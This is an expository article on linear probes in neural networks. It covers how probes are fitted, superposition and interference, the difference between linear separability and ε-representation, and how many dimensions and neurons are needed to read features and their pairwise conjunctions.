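# Linear probes as readouts of features and conjunctions in neural networks

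## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean to read a feature?

A neural network processes an input through a stack of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of d numbers, called activations. A language model produces one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text. We can treat the list as a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space, and in language models d is often several thousand. The numbers result from training rather than from anyone assigning them meanings, and a person can't interpret them by reading the raw list.

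A linear probe consists of a weight vector and a bias. A researcher fits them so that a weighted sum of a network's activations, plus the bias, predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a photograph contains a lion. That property is the feature. Most features discussed below are yes-or-no properties with the value 1 or 0. The researcher runs the network, records its activations and fits the probe to the recordings, without changing the network's own weights.

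Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once. Others were already using similar methods under other names. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice in language processing to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Even earlier, neuroscientists were fitting classifiers to patterns of recorded brain activity to tell what a subject was seeing, which they call decoding.

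Alain and Bengio trained a linear probe on each block of ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, to predict what the picture showed. The probe got 99 percent of the validation images wrong on the raw input and 31 percent wrong on the last block, and the error fell at nearly every step in between. No layer can hold more information about the input than the layer it computes from, so the error fell because the format of the information changed with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump contains all the same information, but a person can't readily see the lion in it. A linear probe measures whether a feature is present in a format that a weighted sum can pick up, which is a narrower question than whether the information is there at all.

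### The recipe

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard procedure closely enough to serve as a template. The researchers wanted to know whether language models represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately from how probable a sentence is.

Training a linear probe starts with labeled examples. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from a newspaper corpus and a library of old books as their grammatical examples. They made a damaged copy of each by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five, or shuffling a stretch of five, and labeled the copies ungrammatical. These labels are noisy, so they had a language model check 5,000 pairs. It judged about 94 percent of the damaged sentences in those pairs to be ungrammatical.

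Next they ran every sentence through the frozen model and kept the activations at one layer for the last token, which is usually a punctuation mark. The model processes text from left to right, so only the activations at the end can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023) probed for the truth of factual statements in *The Geometry of Truth* and had experimental grounds for the same choice. They copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, token by token and layer by layer. The end of the statement and its closing punctuation were among the few places where the swap shifted the model's true-or-false answer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared several options and settled on the average over all tokens.

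Then comes the fitting, for which logistic regression is the usual method. It takes the weighted sum w·x + b of the activations x, squashes it into a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and looks for the w and b that make the true labels as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues minimized

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + α‖w‖²

where N is the number of sentences, yᵢ is the label of sentence i, and α sets how heavily the second term punishes large weights. The penalty limits the probe's capacity, its ability to fit any labels whatever. Because the problem is convex, the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

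For features with numerical values, the counterpart is ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recorded the activations of Meta's Llama-2 models at the last token of each place name or other name, and predicted coordinates or dates from them. They minimized ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where each row of A holds the activations for one name and each row of Y holds the true values. The minimizing W can be computed directly, without iterative search, as W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

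Difference of class means is an even cruder method. The researcher averages the activations of the inputs that have the feature, averages those of the inputs that lack it, and subtracts the second average from the first: w = μ₊ − μ₋. All of these methods produce a weight vector. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) used difference of means, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the two classes) as alternative ways of choosing that vector.

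The probe is then tested on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Wang and colleagues used benchmarks of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, which look little like randomly damaged text. One of their measures was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe beat the model's own sentence probabilities on the English benchmarks. Though fitted only on English, it also beat them on most benchmarks in other languages. For Swedish, with the model Gemma-2-9B, the probe reached 0.83, against 0.66 for the probabilities. The probe did worse than the probabilities on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they make sense ("plausibility"). This counts in its favor, because a probe for grammar should be poor at judging sense.

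Researchers also choose which layer to probe, and trying every layer but reporting only the best one inflates the result. *Character Information in Language Models* quantifies this inflation. Wang and colleagues chose their layer using a separate development set, and found that the middle layers generally did best.

This 2026 paper probed twelve layers per model. Depending on the task, accuracy at the best layer was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than at a layer chosen on other data.

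High accuracy on held-out inputs doesn't show where the information came from. Alain and Bengio found that a probe on the raw pixels of handwritten digits had an error rate of 8 percent, and that passing the pixels through a few untrained layers with random weights reduced it to 2 percent. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. These predicted the coordinates of places with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2's activations. The network therefore adds a good deal, but the static vectors explained more than half as much variance without any network processing the name. A probe result also holds only for the setting that produced it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey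 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

### What one neuron could compute

Written out in full, the readout is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and this is also the first thing a neuron in the next layer computes. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations before it, adds a bias, and passes the result through a simple function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A successful linear probe therefore amounts to a set of input weights with which one neuron could respond to the feature in a single step. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer this as a reason to expect networks to store features linearly in the first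 place: the next layer can use such a feature at once, whereas a feature in some other format would take more than one step to extract.

The word "could" matters here. The probe's weights belong to the researcher, and no neuron in the network need have weights like them.

### Two vectors for one feature

Under the picture that Elhage and colleagues propose, each feature j has a representation vector vⱼ, the direction it adds to the activations when it is present. The activations are the sum

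x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

where m is the number of features and zⱼ is the value of feature j. It is tempting to suppose that one reads a feature along the same direction in which the network writes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show why this need not be so, with two features of a text: it is about a cat, and it is happy.

A network with only two neurons might represent "cat" by the vector (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, but they are far from perpendicular, with an inner product of 0.6. A readout along the representation vector for "cat" therefore also picks up some of "happy". The probe vector (1, −0.75) avoids this because its inner product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with (0.6, 0.8). Similarly, the probe vector (0, 1.25) reads out "happy" without picking up "cat".

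| Text | Activations | Cat, read along (1, 0) | Cat, read along (1, −0.75) | Happy, read along (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| happy only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and happy | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

The stray 0.6 is interference, the error that other active features add to a readout. The readout from probe vector wᵢ is the sum of zⱼ(wᵢ·vⱼ) over all features j. For an exact reading, wᵢ·vᵢ must equal 1 and wᵢ·vⱼ must be 0 for every other feature. The probe vector must therefore be perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

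Garg and colleagues give a more extreme example. They add the same long vector to every representation vector, and another long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. All the representation vectors then point in nearly the same direction, as do all the probe vectors, and each feature's representation vector is nearly perpendicular to its probe vector. The readouts still work to any fixed accuracy, but only because the vectors are long. If neither kind of vector can be much longer than 1, a feature's two vectors must align more closely as the permitted error shrinks. Even in the milder example above, the probe vectors have length 1.25, so they magnify any noise along their direction by a quarter.

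This distinction explains why the fitting methods disagree. If happy texts are equally common among cat texts and other texts, difference of means returns the representation vector, (1, 0). Logistic regression without a penalty, on data it can separate perfectly, moves toward the boundary with the widest gap, which here gives the probe vector, (1, −0.75). Marks and Tegmark count this against logistic regression because they were looking for the direction in which the model represents truth. They also relate the two directions through linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This tilts the direction away from whatever else varies in the data. In the cat example, with very little noise, it turns (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −0.75).

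The tilt helps when reading a feature in data like the training data, but Marks and Tegmark found the plain difference of means more effective for changing what a model does, and about as accurate as a classifier. The tilt may also generalize poorly, since it fits the way other features vary in the training data. That is one possible explanation for a result in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tested probes on medical facts written in several styles. Logistic regression and difference of means scored nearly alike in every style except "note", where difference of means had the higher AUC in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

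### More features than neurons

In two dimensions, two features can both have exact probe vectors, but three features cannot all have them. If the three representation vectors lie along different lines, no nonzero vector is perpendicular to two of them. If two share a line, any probe vector that ignores one of them also ignores the other. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than there are neurons. They produced it in a toy network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 percent, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

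Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active, a readout along its neighbor's direction returns 0.31 where it should return 0. A readout along either of the two directions farther off returns −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a small negative bias offsets the 0.31. The readouts become unreliable when several features are active together and their errors add up, but this seldom happens if each feature is rare. The tradeoff between the number of features and the interference among them is much better in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, though how many features fit is a separate question.

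### Separable, or readable within ε

Because of interference, we have to specify how good a readout must be before a feature counts as linearly represented. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards.

A feature f is linearly separable if some weight vector w gives every input that has the feature a higher score w·x than every input that lacks it. A hyperplane then divides the two groups, though the margin may be arbitrarily small.

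A feature f is ε-linearly represented if some w and b satisfy

|w·x + b − f(x)| < ε

for every input. The readout has to return the value itself, close to 1 or close to 0, every time. With ε below one half this implies separability, since a threshold at one half divides the two groups. The converse fails, and four points are enough to show it. In this plot of two neurons' activations, the letters A and B mark inputs that have only that feature, the small o marks an input with neither, and the star marks an input with both.

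```
2.0 |   B
1.8 |
1.6 |
1.4 |
1.2 |
1.0 |
0.8 |
0.6 |     *
0.4 |                   A
0.2 |
0.0 o----+----+----+----+
    0   0.5  1.0  1.5  2.0
```

The points lie at (0, 0), (2, 0.4), (0.4, 2) and (0.6, 0.6), the last marked with a star. Feature A is present exactly when the horizontal coordinate exceeds 0.5, and B exactly when the vertical one does, so both are linearly separable. But the star is a weighted average of the other three points, with weight one half on (0, 0) and a quarter each on (2, 0.4) and (0.4, 2). The value of any readout of the form w·x + b at the star is therefore the same weighted average of its values at those points. If a readout for A returned the correct values 0, 1 and 0 at the other three points, it would have to return 0.25 at the star, where the correct value is 1. Even with the error spread as evenly as possible, the readout is off by 0.375 at every point.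 If the points are moved to the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the error for both features drops to zero.

Published probe results nearly always address the weaker standard. Accuracy measures how many inputs fall on the correct side of a threshold, and AUC measures how well the probe ranks positive inputs above negative ones. A probe can score perfectly on either even when the classes are barely separated.

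### Combining two features

The difference between the two standards starts to matter when the network has to use the features, for example to detect that two of them are present together. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the forum post that grew into Hänni and colleagues' paper, gives the example of a vision model that might detect a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top". This combination is a conjunction, or AND. The table shows AND alongside OR (at least one is true) and XOR (exactly one is true).

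| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose A and B are ε-linearly represented, with readouts r_A and r_B. One neuron in the next layer can then compute ReLU(r_A + r_B − 1). If both features are present, the readouts sum to within 2ε of 2, so the neuron returns a value within 2ε of 1. If only one is present, the sum is close to 1 and the neuron returns a value between 0 and 2ε. If neither is present, the sum is below 1 and the neuron returns 0, provided ε is below one half. The AND is therefore linearly represented in the next layer, with at most twice the error, and later layers can build on it. Hänni and colleagues' proof sketch gives each readout a separate neuron, but the sum also has to go through its own ReLU, because a weighted sum of those two neurons differs from the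 AND by at least 1/4 on some input even when the readouts are exact.

This fails for the four plotted points, where A and B are merely separable. The sum of the coordinates is 1.2 at the star and 2.4 at each of the points with a single feature, so a neuron that adds them responds more strongly to one feature than to two. Changing the weights does not help, because any weighted sum at the star is an average of its values at the other three points and cannot exceed them all, so no single ReLU neuron can respond to the star alone.

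How bad is this? Hänni and colleagues state that there are separable features whose AND no layer of ReLU neurons, however wide, can make even separable. Their example is the square of points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, where A means that x₁ is positive and B that x₂ is. The example does not bear this out. Three neurons are enough to compute the smaller of the two coordinates,

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

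and this is positive exactly when both features are present. The same three neurons rescue the plotted points, where the smaller coordinate is 0.6 at the star and at most 0.4 elsewhere.

A weaker claim still holds, and it is the one that matters for computation. In the square, inputs with and without the AND lie arbitrarily close together. The output of a ReLU layer changes continuously with its input, so no readout of it can return the AND with an error below one half on every input. If a gap of width δ separates the two groups of inputs, the layer and the readout together need a slope of at least (1 − 2ε)/δ to keep the error within ε. A network therefore needs large weights or additional neurons to reliably use separable features with a thin margin, and large weights magnify interference along with the signal.

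OR and XOR follow from AND by addition and subtraction, since A OR B equals A + B − (A AND B), and A XOR B equals A + B − 2(A AND B). A probe's label can be an XOR of other features without anyone intending it. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a disc was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 percent accuracy. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62 to 75 percent, which could have been mistaken for proof that the model did not represent the board linearly. The black label is the XOR of "this disc is mine" and "white is to move", because a disc is black when exactly one of them is true.

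## What can be read when features are only stored, not combined?

Suppose that no neuron has yet combined two features, as a ReLU neuron can. The activations are then the sum z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ of representation vectors, with at most k of the values zⱼ equal to 1 and the rest 0. Interference is the only obstacle to reading a single feature from this sum, and enough dimensions overcome it. Reading a pair of features involves a second obstacle, which no number of dimensions removes.

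### Reading every feature with its own weighted sum

Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be for all m features to be readable. If at most k features are active on any input and the decoder may use any method, the answer is of order k log(m/k). This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. The decoder picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable representation vectors, such as random ones, this recovers the feature values exactly for every such input. But the decoder has to solve a new optimization problem for each input, which takes far more computation than a linear probe or a single neuron does.

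The choice of vectors also matters, and spreading them as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee that the features can be read. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, the widest separation three vectors can have. These vectors add up to zero, so no decoder can tell an input with all three features from an input with none.

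Linear readout requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues require a fixed probe vector wᵢ to read each feature with error below ε on every input with at most k active features. They show that a dimension d of order k² log m is enough, and d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Up to logarithmic factors, the required dimension grows as the square of the number of active features.

The construction behind the first result sets every entry of every representation vector to +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and uses each vector as its own probe vector. All the vectors have length 1. The overlap vᵢ·vⱼ of two different vectors is an average of d random signs, and the chance that it exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of vectors, so once d reaches 4 log(m)/μ², there is some choice of signs for which no pair overlaps by more than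 μ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the total interference below ε, because at most k active features each add less than ε/k to a readout. The required dimension is then d = 4k² log(m)/ε², or about 22,000 for a million features, ten of them active, and an error below one half. Squaring the number of features doubles this figure, and doubling the number of active features quadruples it.

The lower bound is harder to prove. Representation vectors can all point in nearly the same direction and still be readable with the right probe vectors, so it isn't enough to show that too many vectors in too few dimensions must crowd together. Garg and colleagues therefore use the m-by-m matrix with entries wᵢ·vⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d.

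Suppose some row i had 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them would share a sign. If exactly those k features were active, the readout for feature i would differ from zero by more than ε, even though feature i is absent. So every row must have fewer than 2k such entries. By a theorem of Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small to allow that rank, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains at least one pair with a large entry between them. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough of these pairs overall for some row to have at least 2k large entries. This contradicts the limit on each row, so d must be at least the stated bound.

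Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for the weaker standard of separability, as long as k is below √m. Passing the weighted sum through a ReLU doesn't help either, because a ReLU never reverses the order of the scores.

They also point out that although exponentially many features may be readable, a next layer with d neurons can read only d of them separately, because it takes only d weighted sums of the activations.

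### Every input, or a typical input

The k² comes from requiring the readouts to work on every possible input. Two random vectors in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. On the worst input for a given probe, the k active features all overlap with the probe in the same direction, so the interference is about k/√d. Keeping this below one half requires more than 4k² dimensions. On a typical input, the signs are mixed and the overlaps mostly cancel, leaving interference of about √(k/d), so d only has to grow in proportion to k. A factor of log m remains because the interference must stay small for all m readouts at once.

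In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove two results about readouts that use the features' representation vectors as probes and then apply a threshold. Let m be the number of features, d the dimension of the representation, and k the number of features active at once. If the active features are random and the vectors are well spread, the readouts identify exactly the active features, with high probability, for k up to about d/log m. If the readouts must succeed on every combination of k features, k can only be about √d, even for the most evenly spread vectors.

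Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, where any two vectors overlap by exactly 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, the readout is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 5/7 for a present one, so a threshold between the two always works. With four, some feature's readout can be as high as 4/7 when it is absent and as low as 4/7 when it is present, so no threshold works for every combination. Many individual inputs with more than three active features are still readable, though. In one case they plot, six features are active and a threshold of 6/7 picks out exactly those six.

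The saving from k² to k comes from no longer requiring the readout to work on the worst inputs, not from the threshold. The same theorem for random inputs also covers reading out values, where d has to be of order k log(m)/δ² to keep every readout within a fixed δ of 0 or 1. The threshold removes the need for the error to become very small. When features far outnumber dimensions, some overlaps of about 1/√d are inevitable. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains that these overlaps rule out linear readouts whose error shrinks faster than 1/√d, but a thresholded readout works as long as the total interference stays within its margin.

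It isn't clear which case is closer to a trained network. Features of real text come in related groups (a text about cats is more likely to mention fur), so the active features are not a random draw, but they are also not chosen to make a particular probe fail.

### Two features in one readout

Now let the readout look for a conjunction. Take two features A and B, hold all the other features fixed, and write f(10) for the value of a readout when A is present and B absent, and similarly for the other combinations. Because the activations are a plain sum, a linear readout is

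w·x + b = b + z₁(w·v₁) + z₂(w·v₂) + … + zₘ(w·vₘ)

so switching A on changes it by the same amount whether or not B is present. Hence

f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00) = 0

for every linear readout. For the AND itself, the same combination is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The four errors, added up with these signs, must therefore make up a difference of 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or larger. The readout (A + B)/2 − 1/4 achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 1/4 in all four cases.

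For XOR the combination is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so the largest error is at least 1/2. A readout that always returns 1/2 achieves this minimum. When all four cases are equally common, the best linear readout has an R² of 2/3 for AND and 0 for XOR.

The argument does not depend on superposition and holds in any number of dimensions, even when each feature has its own neuron. But it requires all four combinations of A and B being present or absent to occur. If B never appears without A, then A AND B is the same as B, and a linear readout can return it exactly.

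It follows that a linear readout of AND with an error below 1/4 in all four cases, other features being equal, is evidence that the activations are not a plain sum. Something earlier in the network must have added a component that depends on both features together. (How a hidden layer can do this for many pairs at once is a separate matter.)

Accuracy provides no such evidence. The sum A + B takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a threshold at 3/2 separates the last from the others:

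| A | B | Best linear value for AND | AND | A + B above 3/2? | XOR | A + B above 1/2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | yes | 0 | yes (wrong) |

A probe can thus classify AND perfectly even if the network stores A and B cleanly and does nothing else with them. The conjunction is then linearly separable, but it isn't ε-linearly represented for any ε below 1/4.

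XOR isn't even separable. If a threshold put (1, 0) and (0, 1) above it and (0, 0) and (1, 1) below it, f(10) + f(01) would be larger than f(00) + f(11), but the two sums are equal. A linear probe must get at least one of the four cases wrong, so its accuracy on balanced data is at most 75 percent. It reaches that limit by computing OR, as in the last column of the table.

If a model stores two features but not their XOR, a linear probe can still score 75 percent on XOR when the four cases are equally common. That makes 75 percent the baseline for an XOR probe in a language model, rather than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The baseline rises when the cases are not equally common, because the probe can misclassify only the rarest one. For example, if two independent features are each present in a tenth of the inputs, both are present in one input out of a hundred, so a probe that computes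 OR scores 99 percent on XOR.

On balanced data, every linear score for XOR has an AUC of exactly 0.5, counting ties as half. Swapping present and absent for both features reverses the order of the scores but leaves every XOR label unchanged, so the AUC must equal 1 minus itself.

### Detecting every pair at once

The threshold at 3/2 works perfectly when A and B are the only features. With a million features in superposition, the others interfere with the sum A + B, and the readout has to work for about 500 billion pairs. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how many dimensions this takes.

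In the model, each entry of each representation vector is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d, so the vectors have length close to 1. A random set of k features is active. The probe vector for features i and j is the sum of their representation vectors, vᵢ + vⱼ, and the probe classifies both features as present if its score exceeds a threshold. Without interference, the score would be 0, 1 or 2.

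There are two ways to require that the whole family of probes be correct. The first is that the expected number of wrong answers, over random vectors and random inputs, goes to zero. The second is that the probability of having no wrong answers goes to one. The first condition implies the second, and can require up to twice as many dimensions.

The calculation depends on the pairs with exactly one active feature, of which there are k(m − k), or about ten million when m is a million and k is ten. Their scores should be 1, so with the threshold at 3/2, a probe errs if interference adds more than 1/2. Each score is the sum of two reads, vᵢ·x for the active feature and vⱼ·x for the inactive one. Each read has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d), so the noise in the score has a standard deviation of about √(2k/d).

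The largest of N independent standard Gaussians is about √(2 log N). If all k(m − k) scores were independent, the largest noise among them would be about √(2k/d) · √(2 log(k(m − k))). Setting this equal to 1/2 gives d = 16k log(k(m − k)), which is the threshold for the expected number of errors. This expected number is a sum over the pairs, so it doesn't depend on whether the errors occur together or separately.

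But the scores aren't independent, because all ten million are built from only k active reads and m − k inactive ones. The highest score comes from pairing the highest active read with the highest inactive read. These two extremes have sizes g = √(2 log k) and h = √(2 log(m − k)), so the largest noise is about √(k/d) · (g + h). Setting this equal to 1/2 gives d = 4k(g + h)², which is never more than the threshold for independent scores. The title refers to the same comparison in geometric form. If the active read is plotted on one axis and the inactive read on the other, independent pairs would fill a disc, while the real pairs fill a rectangle inside it.

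The expected number of errors can be large even when there are usually none, because rare cases with a great many errors dominate the average. In these cases, an active feature has an unusually high read, which raises the read of every pair that contains it. Li and colleagues simulated the model with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴ (about a trillion). At 1.2 times the width at the center of the transition, 3,922 of 4,096 random draws had no errors, but the expected number of errors was 2.26. In a deliberately unrealistic case with 1,024⁶⁴ features and 1.5 times the central width, none of the 4,096 draws had errors, but the expected number was about 28 billion billion.

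The threshold of 3/2 is also a poor choice. When ten of a million features are active, 45 pairs have both features active and about ten million have only one. The larger group is likely to contain more extreme noise, so it should get a larger margin. With a threshold of θ, the margin is θ − 1 for pairs with one active feature and 2 − θ for pairs with two. For the no-errors criterion, these should equal √(k/d) · (g + h) and √(k/d) · 2g respectively. Since the margins add up to 1, d = k(3g + h)². The best threshold in this example is about 1.63. Pairs with neither feature active are by far the most numerous, but their scores center on 0 and seldom come near the threshold.

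| Requirement | Threshold | Dimensions, to first order | Multiple of k log m as m outgrows every power of k | m = 10⁶, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected errors go to zero | 3/2 | 8k(g² + h²) | 16 | 2,580 |
| probably no errors | 3/2 | 4k(g + h)² | 8 | 2,190 |
| expected errors go to zero | optimized | 2k(√2·g + √(g² + h²))² | 4 | 1,520 |
| probably no errors | optimized | k(3g + h)² | 2 | 1,370 |

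In the simulations with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴ and 369,072 dimensions, a threshold that splits the slack evenly between the two kinds of pairs gave no errors in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while the threshold of 3/2 gave no errors in only 2.

The figures in the last column are rough at k = 10, because the formulas become exact only as k and m/k grow without limit. The round multiples 16, 8, 4 and 2 are less accurate still, because they treat log k as negligible beside log m, and here it is a sixth of log m. The four figures are actually about 19, 16, 11 and 10 times k log m. Even the formulas in the third column overstate the extremes when k is small. For ten Gaussian numbers, √(2 log N) is 2.15, but each number has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding just 1.28. Li and colleagues use levels defined by such a probability to center their simulations. For a million features, these levels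 would reduce the two widths for "probably no errors" to about 1,460 and 740, though at the center of the transition the chance of no errors is still only about 30 percent with the threshold at 3/2 and 15 percent with the even split.

All of these widths are feasible for language models. If a model stored a million features as a plain sum of random vectors, with ten active at a time, simple threshold probes could detect practically every conjunction on a typical input, even if no neuron had computed one. Li and colleagues leave open how far the no-errors results apply to learned or correlated vectors. A trained probe might also do better than theirs by tilting away from the features that interfere with it most.

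Detecting conjunctions directly takes more dimensions than detecting single features. In the same model, threshold probes for all the single features need k(g + h)² dimensions, about 550 in the example. A decoder that first identified which features were present could then compute any conjunction or XOR of them without further error. Detecting conjunctions with one weighted sum and one threshold instead takes about 2.5 times as many dimensions in the example, and this ratio tends to 1 as m grows faster than every power of k.

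Probing papers usually report average accuracy, which is a much weaker test than either of the two criteria. Li and colleagues show that the fraction of wrong answers goes to zero whenever d/k goes to infinity, however many features there are. In one of their simulated settings, 85 percent of the draws had at least one wrong answer and the expected number of errors was 427, but the expected fraction of wrong answers was below 10⁻²¹. The fraction is so small because nearly all pairs have neither feature active, and those pairs are easy to answer correctly.

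If probes must be right on every set of k active features, including sets chosen with knowledge of the vectors, then reading pairs also takes on the order of k² log m dimensions, at least with the threshold at 3/2. The worst set contains one feature of the pair and the k − 1 features outside the pair that align best with the probe, so the interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k.

These costs belong to storage as a sum of random vectors, and not to conjunctions as such. Li and colleagues give a very different way of storing features that needs only 2k numbers, no matter how large m is. Number the features from 1 to m, and for the set S of active features form the polynomial

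p(y) = the product of (y − l)² over all l in S

which is 0 at the number of every active feature and at least 1 at the number of every other. Store its coefficients as the activations. For a given pair i and j, p(i) + p(j) is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, and it is below 1/2 exactly when both features are active. Twenty numbers would make every conjunction among a million features linearly separable, with ten active at a time and no exceptions. But some of those numbers can run to 120 digits, and the readout would have to be accurate to within a half.

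## How does a hidden layer make every pairwise conjunction readable?

When features are stored as a plain sum, a linear readout of the AND of two features is off by at least 1/4 on some input. To do better, a network needs neurons that respond to two features together. The simplest design gives every pair its own ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) neuron, which makes no error when its inputs are exactly 0 or 1. But m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred features need 4,950 neurons and a million need about 500 billion.

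Hänni and colleagues asked how far a network can reduce this number, and called the task Universal-AND. The input consists of m yes-or-no features, at most k of which are active at once. The task is to build one layer of ReLU neurons from which a linear readout returns the AND of every pair within error ε. Each pair needs its own readout weights, but these belong to the probe or later layer that uses the pair, so only the neurons are counted.

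The layer can use fewer neurons than there are conjunctions because the inputs are sparse. If three features are active, only three of the 500 billion conjunctions are true, so when many pairs share a neuron, two of them are rarely true at once.

### Neurons that read random subsets

Suppose first that each feature has its own input coordinate, so the input has no superposition. Hänni and colleagues build the layer as follows.

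1. For each neuron and each feature, set the weight to 1 with some small probability p and to 0 otherwise. Each neuron then reads a random subset of the features.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if the subset contains no active feature.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

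With a million features, at most three of them active, 300,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each neuron reads about 50,000 features, and each feature goes to about 15,000 neurons. Any two features share about 750 neurons, any three share about 38, and any four share about 2.

A single neuron is a poor detector of any particular pair, since any two of its 50,000 features will set it off. The average over 750 neurons is much better, because those neurons have little in common apart from the pair itself. The error depends on how many features of the pair are active:

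| Active in the pair | Output of a neuron that reads both | Average readout | With k = 3, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 + the number of other active features it reads | 1 + (k − 2)p | 1.05 |
| one | the number of other active features it reads | (k − 1)p | 0.10 |
| neither | that number minus 1, or 0 if that is negative | about k(k − 1)p²/2 | 0.007 |

If both features are active, each of the 750 neurons outputs at least 1. The third active feature adds another 1 in the 38 or so neurons that also read it, which raises the average to 1.05. If only one feature of the pair is active, a neuron needs a second active feature to respond. Each of the two other active features provides one in about 38 neurons, so the average output is about 76/750, or 0.10. If neither is active, a neuron responds only if it reads two of the active features as well as the pair. The post *Toward A Mathematical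 Framework for Computation in Superposition* attributes the errors in the first two cases to triple overlaps and those in the last case to the much rarer quadruple overlaps.

These are averages over the random choice of subsets, but the task requires a small error for every pair on every input. Large errors are most likely when exactly one feature of the pair is active. There are about 5 × 10²³ ways to choose the active feature of the pair, the inactive one and two other active features. For each choice, the probability that the readout reaches 1/4 is below 3 × 10⁻²⁷ by a standard tail bound. The expected number of failures is therefore about 0.001, and the other cases add almost nothing. Nearly every random draw of the subsets gives a layer that keeps the error below 1/4 for all 500 billion pairs and all inputs with up to three active features. Because interference in this circuit can only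 raise a readout, subtracting 1/8 from every readout reduces the largest error to 1/8.

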